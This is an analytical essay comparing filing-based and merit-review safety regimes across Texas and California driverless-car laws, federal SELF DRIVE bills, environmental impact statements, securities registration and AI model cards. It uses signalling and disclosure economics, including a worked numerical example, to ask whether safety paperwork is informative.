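# When Filing a Safety Document Is Enough to Qualify: Evidence from Driverless Cars, Environmental Review, Securities Law and AI

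## Filing, checking and approving

A filing-based regime gives a company a legal benefit for producing or submitting a document, without any official judging the document's quality. The benefit may be a permit, protection from lawsuits or exemption from another rule. Legislators sometimes choose this kind of regime when they want companies to address safety on the record but don't want the delay and expense of a full government review.

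Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed a state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially in Texas without a human driver. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which became law in 2025, requires the company or the manufacturer to supply a written statement that each vehicle can obey traffic law, can bring itself to a stable stop if its driving system fails, and meets requirements on recording equipment, registration, insurance and federal standards. The company must also certify that it has given the state a plan for emergency crews dealing with the vehicle. If the application contains everything required, the Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" it. The authorisation costs nothing and does not expire, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Neither the company nor the manufacturer has to submit test results or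 crash records, or explain how it knows that the statement is true.

These authorisations cover ordinary traffic. The state's register listed 577 Waymo vehicles and 42 Tesla vehicles on the day enforcement began (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's*, 2026). In September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, onto the streets of Austin (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). A pedestrian crossing in front of one might reasonably ask what anyone can learn from the signed statement, and whether the duty to sign it made the car any safer.

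### What an official checks

In the Texas department's completeness check, an official confirms that every required item is present, without judging whether it is true or adequate. In a merit review, an official judges whether the evidence shows the product or project to be acceptable, and can refuse it. Nevada, dealing with two of the same companies, works closer to that model. In August 2026 the commissioners of the Nevada Transportation Authority unanimously approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and a third firm, Aviari, to run paid driverless services in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications for Tesla, Waymo and Aviari* (2026), they limited Tesla to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months and the other two to 1,000 each. The companies also need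 separate permission from the county to serve the airport. We can infer little from the unanimous vote about how closely the commissioners studied the safety evidence, but they had the power to refuse the applications, which the Texas department lacks once the paperwork is in order.

The Texas statement is also a form of self-certification, in which the company declares that it meets the rule and the authority may investigate later. American car regulation has worked this way for decades. A manufacturer certifies before sale that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, then enforces the standards through investigations and recalls. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the agency's 2017 guidance, describes this division of responsibilities.

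Self-certification of brakes or tyres is easier to check than the Texas statement, though, because federal standards must be objective and have test procedures that a manufacturer can run. An outsider can repeat the test and expose a false certificate. No such federal test yet exists for driving itself. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Until it finishes, each company decides how much testing justifies the claim that a vehicle can obey traffic law.

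A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Critics can examine it for weak steps, whereas a bare declaration gives them little to argue with. In June 2026, the United States, China, Japan and European countries voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. NHTSA noted that the draft proposal required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. But requiring this type of document does not determine how a state grants permission. A state could accept a safety case after checking only that it was complete, without anyone in government following the argument.

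A legislature can attach benefits other than permits to a filing. A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would offer one to AI developers that publish certain documents about their models. Congress could also reward filing with preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. Texas similarly overrides local law by forbidding its cities to regulate driverless vehicles, but that ban protects every operator, whether or not it has filed anything.

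### Five arrangements

Rules about safety documents differ in what they let the authority do before the activity starts. The scale below orders them from no control to the most control.

1. A company may publish a safety document, and no permission or immunity depends on it.
2. The law requires a document, but nobody has to approve it. NHTSA's order on crash reporting is a simple example: companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and they do not wait for the agency's consent before they carry on driving.
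3. The company receives permission once its filing is complete, as in Texas.
4. The company receives permission when a waiting period runs out, unless the authority objects. A drug company, for instance, may start testing a new compound on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.
5. The company receives permission only after the authority has reviewed the merits and agreed.

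The purest filing-based regime grants permission once a filing is complete. A regime with a waiting period is harder to classify because its effect depends on what officials do with the time. If they read each application closely and object to any faults, the result resembles merit review. If they have no staff to read it, the applicant gets permission by filing and waiting. A voluntary document, or a compulsory one that nobody approves, does not create a filing-based regime on its own, but another law can do so by attaching a benefit to the document.

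In a merit review, the statute determines what counts as merit. A manufacturer that wants to deploy vehicles commercially without meeting every federal standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in 2026, as Reason reported in *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). NHTSA has to publish each application, take public comments and publish its decision. It also has to find that the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with the federal vehicle-safety statute, and that the applicant meets one of four grounds. Two require safety at least equal to what the standards provide. The third, for low-emission vehicles, allows some loss of safety if it is not unreasonable. The fourth is economic hardship for a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.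 Applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on one of the first three, according to NHTSA, but the hardship ground shows that even a thorough review can depend partly on something other than safety.

The scale ranks only the control applied before an activity starts. After that, a company may still face ruinous lawsuits for lying in a document that nobody approved, or may go years without further scrutiny if its permit was fully reviewed.

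### The four documents

Texas began enforcing its rule only in May 2026, so evidence on what filing does has to come mostly from elsewhere. Much of it comes from four legally distinct kinds of document.

Driverless-vehicle companies write voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs), public documents that describe their approach to safety. NHTSA introduced the VSSA in its 2017 guidance, which covers 12 topics such as cybersecurity, crashworthiness and what the vehicle does when its driving system fails. For each topic, NHTSA invites the company to acknowledge either that it considered the matter during development or that the matter does not apply, which is much less than a safety case contains. NHTSA links to the documents on an index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, where it warns that a listing "does not constitute Federal endorsement or approval". The index lists 26 companies, plus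 nine whose links NHTSA has removed as inactive, and Tesla is in neither group. Whether a company writes a VSSA makes no difference to its standing under federal law, so the VSSA belongs at the voluntary end of the scale.

A VSSA can move further up the scale in some states, which may consider it when they decide on permits, as NHTSA acknowledged in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, has asked NHTSA to make VSSAs compulsory and to set up a process for evaluating them. Making them compulsory without evaluation would move them only one place up the scale, and evaluation would amount to merit review only if NHTSA could also keep a vehicle off the road. NHTSA replied to the Board that its 2017 guidance keeps to a voluntary approach. It has since announced, in *Updating and Expanding Guidance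 on Safe Development and Deployment*, that it will replace that guidance, releasing drafts chapter by chapter.

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to prepare a detailed study, called an environmental impact statement (EIS), before a major action that significantly affects the environment, such as building a highway or approving a mine. Consultants often do much of the drafting, but the agency is responsible for the result and publishes it for other agencies and the public. A court can set aside a decision if the agency skipped the study or did it inadequately, but the Supreme Court settled in 1989 that the Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. On the scale, the EIS is a mandatory document with no approval. A mining company cannot get its permit until the study is finished, but the agency decides on the permit under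 a different statute, with its own test.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell securities to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company writes the statement with help from its bankers, lawyers and auditors. It describes the company's business, finances and risks, and investors receive the main part as a prospectus. Sales cannot begin until the statement takes effect, by default 20 days after filing, though most companies delay that date while SEC staff send comments. The SEC can stop a registration that is materially false or incomplete, but not because the investment looks poor. The process is best classified as permission after a waiting period, in which the regulator can object only to the quality of the disclosure.

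AI developers write model cards, documents that describe a model's uses, tests, limits and risks. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018 as a short summary, but the leading laboratories now publish much longer versions, often called system cards. The cards are for customers, researchers and anyone else interested, and developers do not have to submit them to an authority before selling the model. Most model cards began as voluntary publications and belong in the same category as the VSSA, although California and the European Union have since made some disclosures of this kind compulsory for certain developers.

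These differences limit how far findings from one field apply to another. A federal agency studying its own highway has different motives from a start-up describing its own robotaxi, and a vague sentence that has no consequences in a VSSA could bring a lawsuit in a prospectus. Evidence about environmental studies may well help predict what AI companies will do with model cards, but that prediction requires an argument that the same mechanism is at work in both.

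### Three tests of whether a document works

People who say that a safety document works may mean that it is informative, in that it helps a reader tell a careful company from a careless one, or a safe product from a dangerous one. A state that consults VSSAs when it issues permits relies on them to be informative in this sense. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, doubts that the present form goes far enough. In comments that NHTSA summarised, it objected that the agency does not ask companies how they will share data that "could validate or contradict safety claims". A document can also be accurate without being informative. If every company truthfully writes that it considered cybersecurity, a reader still cannot tell which of them did so well.

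Another possible meaning is that the filer behaves more safely, which can happen even if no outsider reads the document. An engineer who has to write down what a vehicle does when a sensor fails may discover that nobody has decided. NHTSA estimates that preparing a VSSA takes about 600 hours, including 90 hours each for fallback behaviour, validation methods and data recording, but that time is spent describing a safety programme rather than improving it. The opposite outcome is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the documents and offices that a rule requires but does not change its underlying conduct. The two are difficult to tell apart when filing is voluntary. By NHTSA's count in late 2024, 27 of 59 companies in the field had published a VSSA, and if those 27 proved safer, it might be because careful companies are more likely to publish.

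The hardest test is whether fewer people come to harm. Measuring this requires counts of injuries or other damage and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, but we can't tell whether the vehicles were becoming safer without knowing how far they drove. Even if the crash rate fell, the cause might be better software that the company would have written anyway. Even with accurate paperwork, a review does badly on this test if it spends two years holding back a driverless service that would injure fewer people than the human drivers it replaces.

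## Vehicle laws that grant permission on receipt of a document

Driverless cars were carrying passengers in Texas before the state required their operators to file anything. Quartz (2026) reported that under the earlier rules, companies needed little more than basic insurance, onboard cameras and vehicles able to obey traffic law. S.B. 2807 keeps much of that permissive approach. Any vehicle with an automated driving system may still operate in the state if it meets six conditions when the system is driving on a public road. Only commercial driverless services need the new authorisation. Driving without it is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

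### How the Texas statement becomes a permit

Under section 545.456(b) of the Texas Transportation Code, an applicant must supply only contact details, a description of each vehicle, the certificate about the emergency plan and a written statement. In that statement, the company promises to meet the same six conditions that the law already imposes on every automated vehicle.

Some of these promises, such as insurance and registration, are easy to check. The promise about driving is much harder to disprove, because the company acknowledges only that each vehicle is "capable of" complying with traffic law. If a vehicle runs a red light, the company can reply that it stops at nearly all of them, and the Act sets no failure rate above which a vehicle no longer counts as capable.

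Subsection (c) requires the department to approve a complying application and issue an operating number, so a company can get a permit by filing the statement. The subsection gives an official no ground to reject a complete application, even if the official has read news reports of the company's crashes.

When the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles consulted on its draft rules in 2025, the City of Dallas asked it to require safety documentation, including crash history. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the department replied that the statute did not allow it to demand crash history. Austin wanted companies to disclose their vehicles' level of automation and to train local emergency crews before launching, and one member of the public wanted the vehicles to pass a driving test. The department said these requests also fell outside its authority. Two industry associations and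 three companies, including Lyft and the truck developer Torc Robotics, supported the draft.

Applicants use the finished form to provide each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model, along with the statement and the certificate. The department also requires an authorised signature, which would help prove who made a false statement. The Office of the Texas Governor (2025) reviewed the application rule and found it consistent with state policy.

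A company must report any material change within 30 days. At Austin's prompting, the department clarified that adding a vehicle counts as a material change. But it refused to require notice when a company removes the controls for a human driver, raises the speed its vehicles can reach, or makes a major change to their operational design domain (the roads, weather and hours for which the driving system is designed). The company must revise its statement only if the change affects one of the six conditions or the emergency plan.

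Once a company has an authorisation, it maintains its own list of vehicles and can add a new model without a fresh application. This matters for the Cybercab, which has no driver controls. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that Tesla's list reached that number in late November after the company added 285 cars in a day, although riders had logged only 518 of the listed cars. The list therefore seems a poor guide to how many vehicles are carrying passengers.

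### Who has filed

When enforcement began, the register listed 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Zoox, in addition to those from Waymo and Tesla. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency plans from 16 companies, including the truck developers Aurora, Kodiak AI and Waabi. Companies must submit a plan before they can be authorised, so some of those listed may not yet have authorisation.

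Tesla's filing shows that Texas relies on companies' own claims about how automated their vehicles are. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise it, while at Level 4 it drives itself within set conditions and needs nobody to take over. S.B. 2807 defines an automated motor vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or 5, so any company that applies is claiming at least Level 4. According to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026), Tesla certified its vehicles at that level after previously claiming only Level 2. The robotaxis may well meet the higher level, but Tesla didn't have to give the state any evidence for the change, and an outsider can't judge it from the register.

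### How Texas can take the permit away

TxDMV can act faster on missing paperwork than on a dangerous vehicle. If a company fails to report a material change, or does not answer a request for an up-to-date document within five days, TxDMV may suspend its authorisation immediately. It must lift the suspension promptly once it receives the document. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked for ten business days to answer requests. TxDMV refused, reasoning that a company responsibly operating a safe vehicle should not find it difficult to certify such basic information.

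A different procedure, in section 545.459, applies when a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. The danger has to be serious: the vehicle's operation must have caused serious bodily injury or be likely to. Under Texas law that means, roughly, an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, disfigures someone permanently or costs them the use of a body part for a long time. The department then has to go through these steps:

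1. It sends the company a notice of intent, summarises its evidence and allows a reasonable period for correcting the fault.
2. The company corrects the fault and certifies that it has done so, explaining how, for example by describing an adjustment to the driving system. If it does this in time, it keeps its authorisation.
3. If the company does not comply, the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 days to complete it. The decision takes effect only when it becomes final.
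4. The company can then ask for a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the office does not hold the hearing within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

A company can end a suspension at any time by correcting the fault and certifying the correction. Because the law requires an actual correction, the department could proceed against a company whose certificate was false, but section 545.459 does not provide for an inspection or test drive to check whether the fault was fixed. The section does require the company to explain its engineering, which the original application did not. Texas therefore cannot ask for a technical explanation until a vehicle has seriously injured someone or is likely to.

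These limits matter because the department may suspend or restrict an authorisation only under section 545.459 or the paperwork rule. Police can still enforce traffic law, and any citation goes to the company that holds the authorisation.

The public can now also file complaints online, through a process the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced on 2 June in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department warns on its programme page that it is unlikely to act on cases that fall short of serious bodily injury or death. The page has no figures for complaints, notices of intent or suspensions, so it is unclear how the department has used its powers since May.

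### Federal bills from 2017 to 2026

Members of Congress have tried to base national rules on a similar document. The first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in September 2017, would have required companies developing automated vehicles to submit a "safety assessment certification" explaining how they were addressing safety. NHTSA would have had two years to write a rule specifying the contents, including the test results and data needed to show that a vehicle was likely to remain safe. Until then, companies would have sent the agency the kind of safety assessment letter described in its existing guidance. The bill would have barred the agency from making testing or deployment depend on its review of the certifications.

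The U.S. Senate's version, the *AV START Act* (2017), was more explicit about the review. As introduced, Section 9 required a manufacturer to submit a safety evaluation report when it began testing and again at least 90 days before selling the vehicle. The report had to cover nine subjects, including cybersecurity, crash protection and the system's capabilities and limits. The Secretary of Transportation had to review each report and could ask for more information, but could not make manufacture, testing or sale conditional on that review.

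If an official had found a serious weakness in the report on the first of those 90 days, the agency could have questioned the manufacturer and used the report in an investigation under its existing powers. But it could not have used the weakness as grounds to delay the launch. Officials would have had time to read the report but not the power to object, which is usually what makes a waiting period useful.

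The Senate bill nevertheless had features that could have made the report informative. It required the Secretary to publish the report, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. A senior company official had to certify that, to their knowledge, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact. Manufacturers had to update it every year and disclose significant differences between actual and predicted performance. The duty to report on a subject ended once NHTSA had a safety standard covering it, which suggests the sponsors saw the report as a stopgap. A Senate committee replaced the bill's text that November, and the full Senate never voted on the bill.

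In February, Representative Bob Latta introduced the latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would forbid a manufacturer to sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless the manufacturer "has developed a safety case". The safety case must use evidence and argument to support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It must describe the hardware and software, the hazard analysis and the conditions in which the system can drive. It must also explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians, obeys traffic law and stops safely, and give the acceptance criteria, the thresholds the manufacturer used to decide that performance was good enough.

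This is a far more demanding document than the Texas statement, but the manufacturer would have to give it to NHTSA only on request and could start selling before the agency had read it. The bill does not require anyone to publish the safety case, so the public might see less than under the 2017 Senate bill, even though the company would have written more. NHTSA could request the safety case, investigate, and fine a manufacturer that had none.

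The bill also requires the Secretary to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027 that makes a safety case mandatory for each version of a driving system. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the Secretary only has to explain why in a report to Congress. The standard would cover whether a safety case exists and what it contains. It would not necessarily set a minimum level of driving performance, although the Secretary could write separate standards on driving competence.

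### What the 2026 safety case would secure

Besides permission to sell, the safety case would give a manufacturer protection from state and local bans. Under the 2026 bill's preemption clause, no state or city could prohibit the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of an automated vehicle, "in whole or in part", if its manufacturer develops the required safety case. The 2017 Senate bill also overrode state rules on vehicle design and performance, but it did so whether or not the manufacturer produced the report.

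States would keep control of traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue under common law. The bill leaves unclear whether states could still require a permit to operate driverless vehicles. A manufacturer could argue that refusing a permit amounts to a partial ban on introducing the vehicle. The state could answer that it was regulating the vehicle's use on its roads, not its sale. Courts would probably have to settle the question.

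Courts might also have to judge the safety case itself. The clause protects a manufacturer whose safety case meets the federal requirements, so a state could argue that a particular safety case was too weak to qualify. If no federal official had read it, the first outsider to examine it closely might be a judge in a preemption lawsuit.

The bill would also forbid states to require their own reports of the crashes it covers. A new federal database would collect those reports instead, and state regulators could see them under confidentiality rules. Manufacturers would have to report every quarter, for five years, how many miles their automated vehicles had driven. This is arguably the bill's most useful safety provision, because it would help relate the harm the vehicles cause to how much they are driven. The mileage rule was due by 30 September 2026, but the bill had not become law by then.

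Supporters have tried to pass the bill's provisions as part of larger legislation. They put them into the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a wider package on car safety, which they hoped to pass as part of the five-year surface transportation bill. The wording has varied between versions, and the clauses described here come from the February text.

The surface transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would authorise $580 billion for roads, transit and railways, according to NACo (2026), the association of US counties. It passed the House transportation committee in May, with one member of each party voting against it. The Senate was still writing its own version in June, with a deadline of 30 September, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026).

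After Democrats won the House in November, campaigners petitioned them to abandon the bill. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, wrote that the bill would allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles. Representative Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said that he will not start from scratch. But any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the next House would have to introduce the legislation again. As of early December 2026, a safety case does not yet protect a manufacturer from state law.

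### The argument from self-certification

Sponsors of these bills can argue that asking a robotaxi company to certify its own vehicle extends a system the United States has used for nearly 60 years. Congress created federal vehicle standards in 1966 and made manufacturers responsible for certifying that they complied. A manufacturer attaches a label certifying compliance, and NHTSA later buys some vehicles and tests them. The law forbids a company to issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was materially false. European governments chose type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it.

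Supporters add that officials could not easily do better at present. Without a federal test of driving competence, a regulator might reject a good system or approve a bad one after delaying both. Any delay could lead to avoidable deaths if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas told a hearing in February that the data increasingly show automated vehicles reducing crashes and preventing serious injuries, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

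Under self-certification, the public would still have some protection after a launch, because NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect even where no specific standard applies. In April a Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the company then recalled about 3,500 vehicles. Recall repairs are faster than they used to be because a company can often update a whole fleet's software remotely.

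The comparison with ordinary cars is weaker than it looks, however, because there is no published test for what the company certifies, that the vehicle can obey traffic law. The lack of a test is a good reason to doubt that an official could grade a driving system precisely, but it is also a reason to have someone other than the company examine the evidence. Recalls also begin only after someone discovers a defect, which on a public road may mean after a crash.

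The Center for Auto Safety and other safety organisations opposed the 2017 bills. Their main complaint was that Congress would override state rules before any federal performance standard existed to replace them. That complaint also applies to the 2026 bill. A manufacturer could rely on the preemption clause as soon as it had a qualifying safety case, while the Secretary would have four years just to recommend which new standards might be needed.

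### California's review of the safety case

California requires a similar document, called a safety case, but its Department of Motor Vehicles reviews it and can reject it. The department issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver on board, then for testing without one and finally for deployment. Under rules the department adopted in April 2026, a company must submit the safety case and must complete a minimum test mileage before it can advance.

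The Texas and California laws both use the words "shall approve", but they set different conditions for approval. The Texas department must approve an application once it complies with the department's rules. California's Vehicle Code requires approval only if the applicant has submitted the information and completed the testing needed to satisfy the department that the vehicles are safe to operate on public roads, so an official who finds the safety case unconvincing can refuse. The California department can also suspend a permit immediately if it considers the vehicles an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise in 2023, while the Texas department must give the company time to correct the fault.

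California has no accepted test of driving competence either, and its mileage requirement is a rough substitute. The department's drafts published in 2025 set the minimum for light vehicles at 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Police in the United States record about two crashes per million miles driven. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have better than a one-in-three chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. Meeting the requirement therefore can't establish that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, though the testing can expose a system that is plainly unready. That judgment depends mostly on the safety case and on whether the department's staff can find its weak points.

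This caution delayed California's experience with driverless heavy trucks. Before the new rules, the state did not allow companies to test or deploy automated trucks of more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. By the time California changed its rules, Texas had about a year more experience with these trucks and had been exposed to whatever risk they brought. California's draft rules set the minimum for heavy trucks at 500,000 test miles, ten times the figure for cars.

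Drivers' organisations think the extra caution is justified, and they have jobs at stake as well as safety. The Teamsters union lobbied successfully to keep heavy trucks out of the 2017 federal bills, which is why the Senate's text covered only vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less. It later backed California bills to require a trained person on board heavy automated trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who run their own small businesses, has pressed for mandatory safety reporting in place of voluntary disclosure. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, described public wariness and litigation as the trucks move from testing to deployment.

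The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act covers any motor vehicle with an automated driving system, regardless of weight. A manufacturer could therefore obtain the same protection from state bans for a driverless lorry as for a small robotaxi, by developing a safety case that NHTSA might never ask to see.

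## Why a document anyone can file may say little about who filed it

A careful robotaxi company and a careless one can sign the same Texas statement, and both will appear on the state's register. The signature helps a passenger tell them apart only if the careless company had some reason not to sign. Economists described the general problem in the 1970s, using the example of job applicants and their education.

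### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity before hiring them. Education separates the productive applicants from the rest only if the productive ones need less money, time or effort to get it. If all applicants need the same amount, they face the same choice and make it the same way.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity. An amount *y* of it costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups.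 Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 raises the more productive workers' costs without improving the sorting. By the same reasoning, a regulator that demands a longer safety document learns more from it only if careless companies find the extra pages harder to write than careful ones do.

Spence also showed that a requirement can last for years without distinguishing productive applicants from unproductive ones. If education is easy enough to get and employers assume that people without it are unproductive, everyone gets it. Employers then never meet a productive applicant without it, so they have no reason to drop the assumption. Spence called such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A safety filing that is easy to produce can become the same kind of requirement.

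The document also has to be easier to produce for filers who have more of the quality the reader cares about. A large company with experienced regulatory lawyers may find a safety document easier to produce than a start-up does. In that case a polished document is evidence of a good legal department, and the start-up may still have the safer car.

Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to acquire, from indices, which they cannot change. A person's past record is an index, and so is a company's crash history if someone has recorded it accurately. When Dallas asked Texas to collect crash histories, it was asking for an index to supplement a signal that any applicant could produce.

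### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to permits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies want permission to run driverless cars, and 70 of them are careful. Permission is worth 50 to each company, the document costs 2 to write, and the state grants permission to everyone who files. Each company gains 48 by filing, so all 100 file. Someone reading one of the documents should still put the chance that the company that filed it is careful at 70 per cent.

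Now suppose that a court or regulator later imposes a penalty *L*, with probability *q*, on each careless company that files. A careless company's expected gain falls to 48 − *qL*, so it stays out only if *qL* exceeds 48. With a penalty of 100, the authorities have to catch more than 48 per cent of careless filers. If they do, only the 70 careful companies file, and filing shows for certain that a company is careful, even though the document's wording is the same. But if the legislature caps the penalty at 1, a careless company that is certain to pay it still gains 47, so no rate of checking will deter it. Caps therefore matter in any law that relies on penalties for false filings, including some of the new AI laws. A company's limited assets can also act as a cap, since a start-up with assets of 20 cannot pay a penalty of 100.

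The state could instead review applications and refuse careless companies before they start. A refused company loses only the 2 it spent on the document. If reviewers refuse careless applicants with probability *q*, a careless company expects to gain 50(1 − *q*) − 2 by applying, so it will apply unless *q* exceeds 0.96. Even a strict review therefore deters very few careless companies from applying.

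The review can still screen out some careless companies, however. Suppose all 100 companies apply, and the reviewers refuse 60 per cent of the careless ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the careful ones. On average, 66.5 careful companies and 12 careless ones get permission, so the careful share rises to about 85 per cent. The state also wrongly turns away an average of 3.5 careful companies.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Careful companies permitted | Careless companies permitted | Careful share |
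|---|---|---|---|
| Filing is enough, with no penalty | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Later penalty of 100 for 60% of careless filers | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Later penalty of 1 for 60% of careless filers | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Review that refuses 60% of careless and 5% of careful applicants | 66.5 | 12 | 85% |

When careless companies are equally likely to be caught either way, a large penalty works better than a review in this example. But the penalty deters only companies that expect it. A careless company that underestimates the risk of a penalty gets its permit and puts cars on the road before it is punished. A review stops some careless companies before anyone is hurt, whatever the size of the fine. It also becomes gradually more effective as reviewers improve, whereas a penalty that is slightly too small deters nobody in the example. Real companies differ in how much they want a permit, so in practice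 raising the penalty would deter them a few at a time.

Letting refused companies reapply weakens the review. If a company can resubmit the same application for another 2, with an independent chance of success, 64 per cent of careless companies will get through within two attempts, and the careful share falls to about 78 per cent. Raising the cost of applying has the opposite effect. If an application costs 25, a careless company will not apply once its chance of refusal passes 50 per cent, while a careful company facing a 5 per cent chance still will. Both would pay the same fee, but the careful company is more likely to be approved, so the review now deters careless companies as well as screening them.

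The example assumes that careful and careless companies value the benefit equally. That is roughly plausible for a permit, although careless companies should expect to pay more in damages once they start operating. It is a poor assumption for immunity from lawsuits, because the companies most likely to injure people gain the most from it. Suppose immunity is worth 10 to a careful company and 80 to a careless one, and the document costs 12. Then only careless companies file, so the document is a warning sign. A legislature may therefore need stronger checks when it offers immunity in return for a document than when it offers a permit.

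### Why silence might expose a bad company

Another economic argument is more encouraging about voluntary documents. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies can have an incentive to reveal even mediocre results when readers assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

Suppose independent testers give every company a safety rating from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of companies at each level. A company can publish its rating or withhold it, but cannot alter it. If every company withheld its rating, a reader would assume the average of 3, so companies rated 4 and 5 would do better to publish. The remaining companies would then average 2, so those rated 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and companies rated 2 would publish too. Only companies rated 1 would gain nothing by publishing, so readers could infer their rating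 from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument assumes that publishing costs little and that readers know the company has the information, can trust what it publishes, and agree on which results are good. It also assumes that readers will take silence as a sign of bad results.

A VSSA contains no verified rating that readers could trust or use to compare companies, so it is hard to tell what Tesla's absence from NHTSA's index means. Readers could learn more from a company's silence if NHTSA invited companies to publish something that a careless company could not truthfully supply, such as an independently verified crash rate below a stated level.

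Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The other, the receiver, then acted with or without it. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the process stopped short of full disclosure. The amount they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

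Even a little misplaced trust can let low-rated companies benefit from staying silent. In the ratings example, if readers assume that a silent company deserves 2.5, companies rated 1 and 2 will both stay silent. Their true average is 1.5, so readers overrate them by a full point on average.

Regulators may read more suspiciously than players in a laboratory because it is their job. But the finding about feedback is worrying for safety documents, because a passenger who trusts a silent company will nearly always arrive unharmed, even if the company is careless, and so will rarely learn that the trust was a mistake.

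### Paperwork that drifts away from the work

The economic models treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows whether it is careful, but in a real company, the people who write the safety document may have little contact with the people who build the car.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because outsiders expect them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly. Following them to the letter would disrupt the work, and inspecting the work closely would record the mismatch. So organisations let their daily activity differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep goals vague and avoid collecting awkward data. In one of their examples, hospitals aim to treat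 patients instead of curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Managers assume that professionals are doing their jobs, and outsiders assume the same of the managers. A safety team might sincerely write a procedure that the software team never has time to follow.

Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to matter more where customers can easily evaluate what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect each car and even discredit it legally, they argued, but cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. A driverless car resembles both, because its brakes are easy to inspect but its ability to drive, like a graduate's education, becomes apparent slowly and in situations that examiners did not anticipate. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory but did not measure how often decoupling happens, so their article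 gives a reason to look for it in safety documents without proving that it occurs there.

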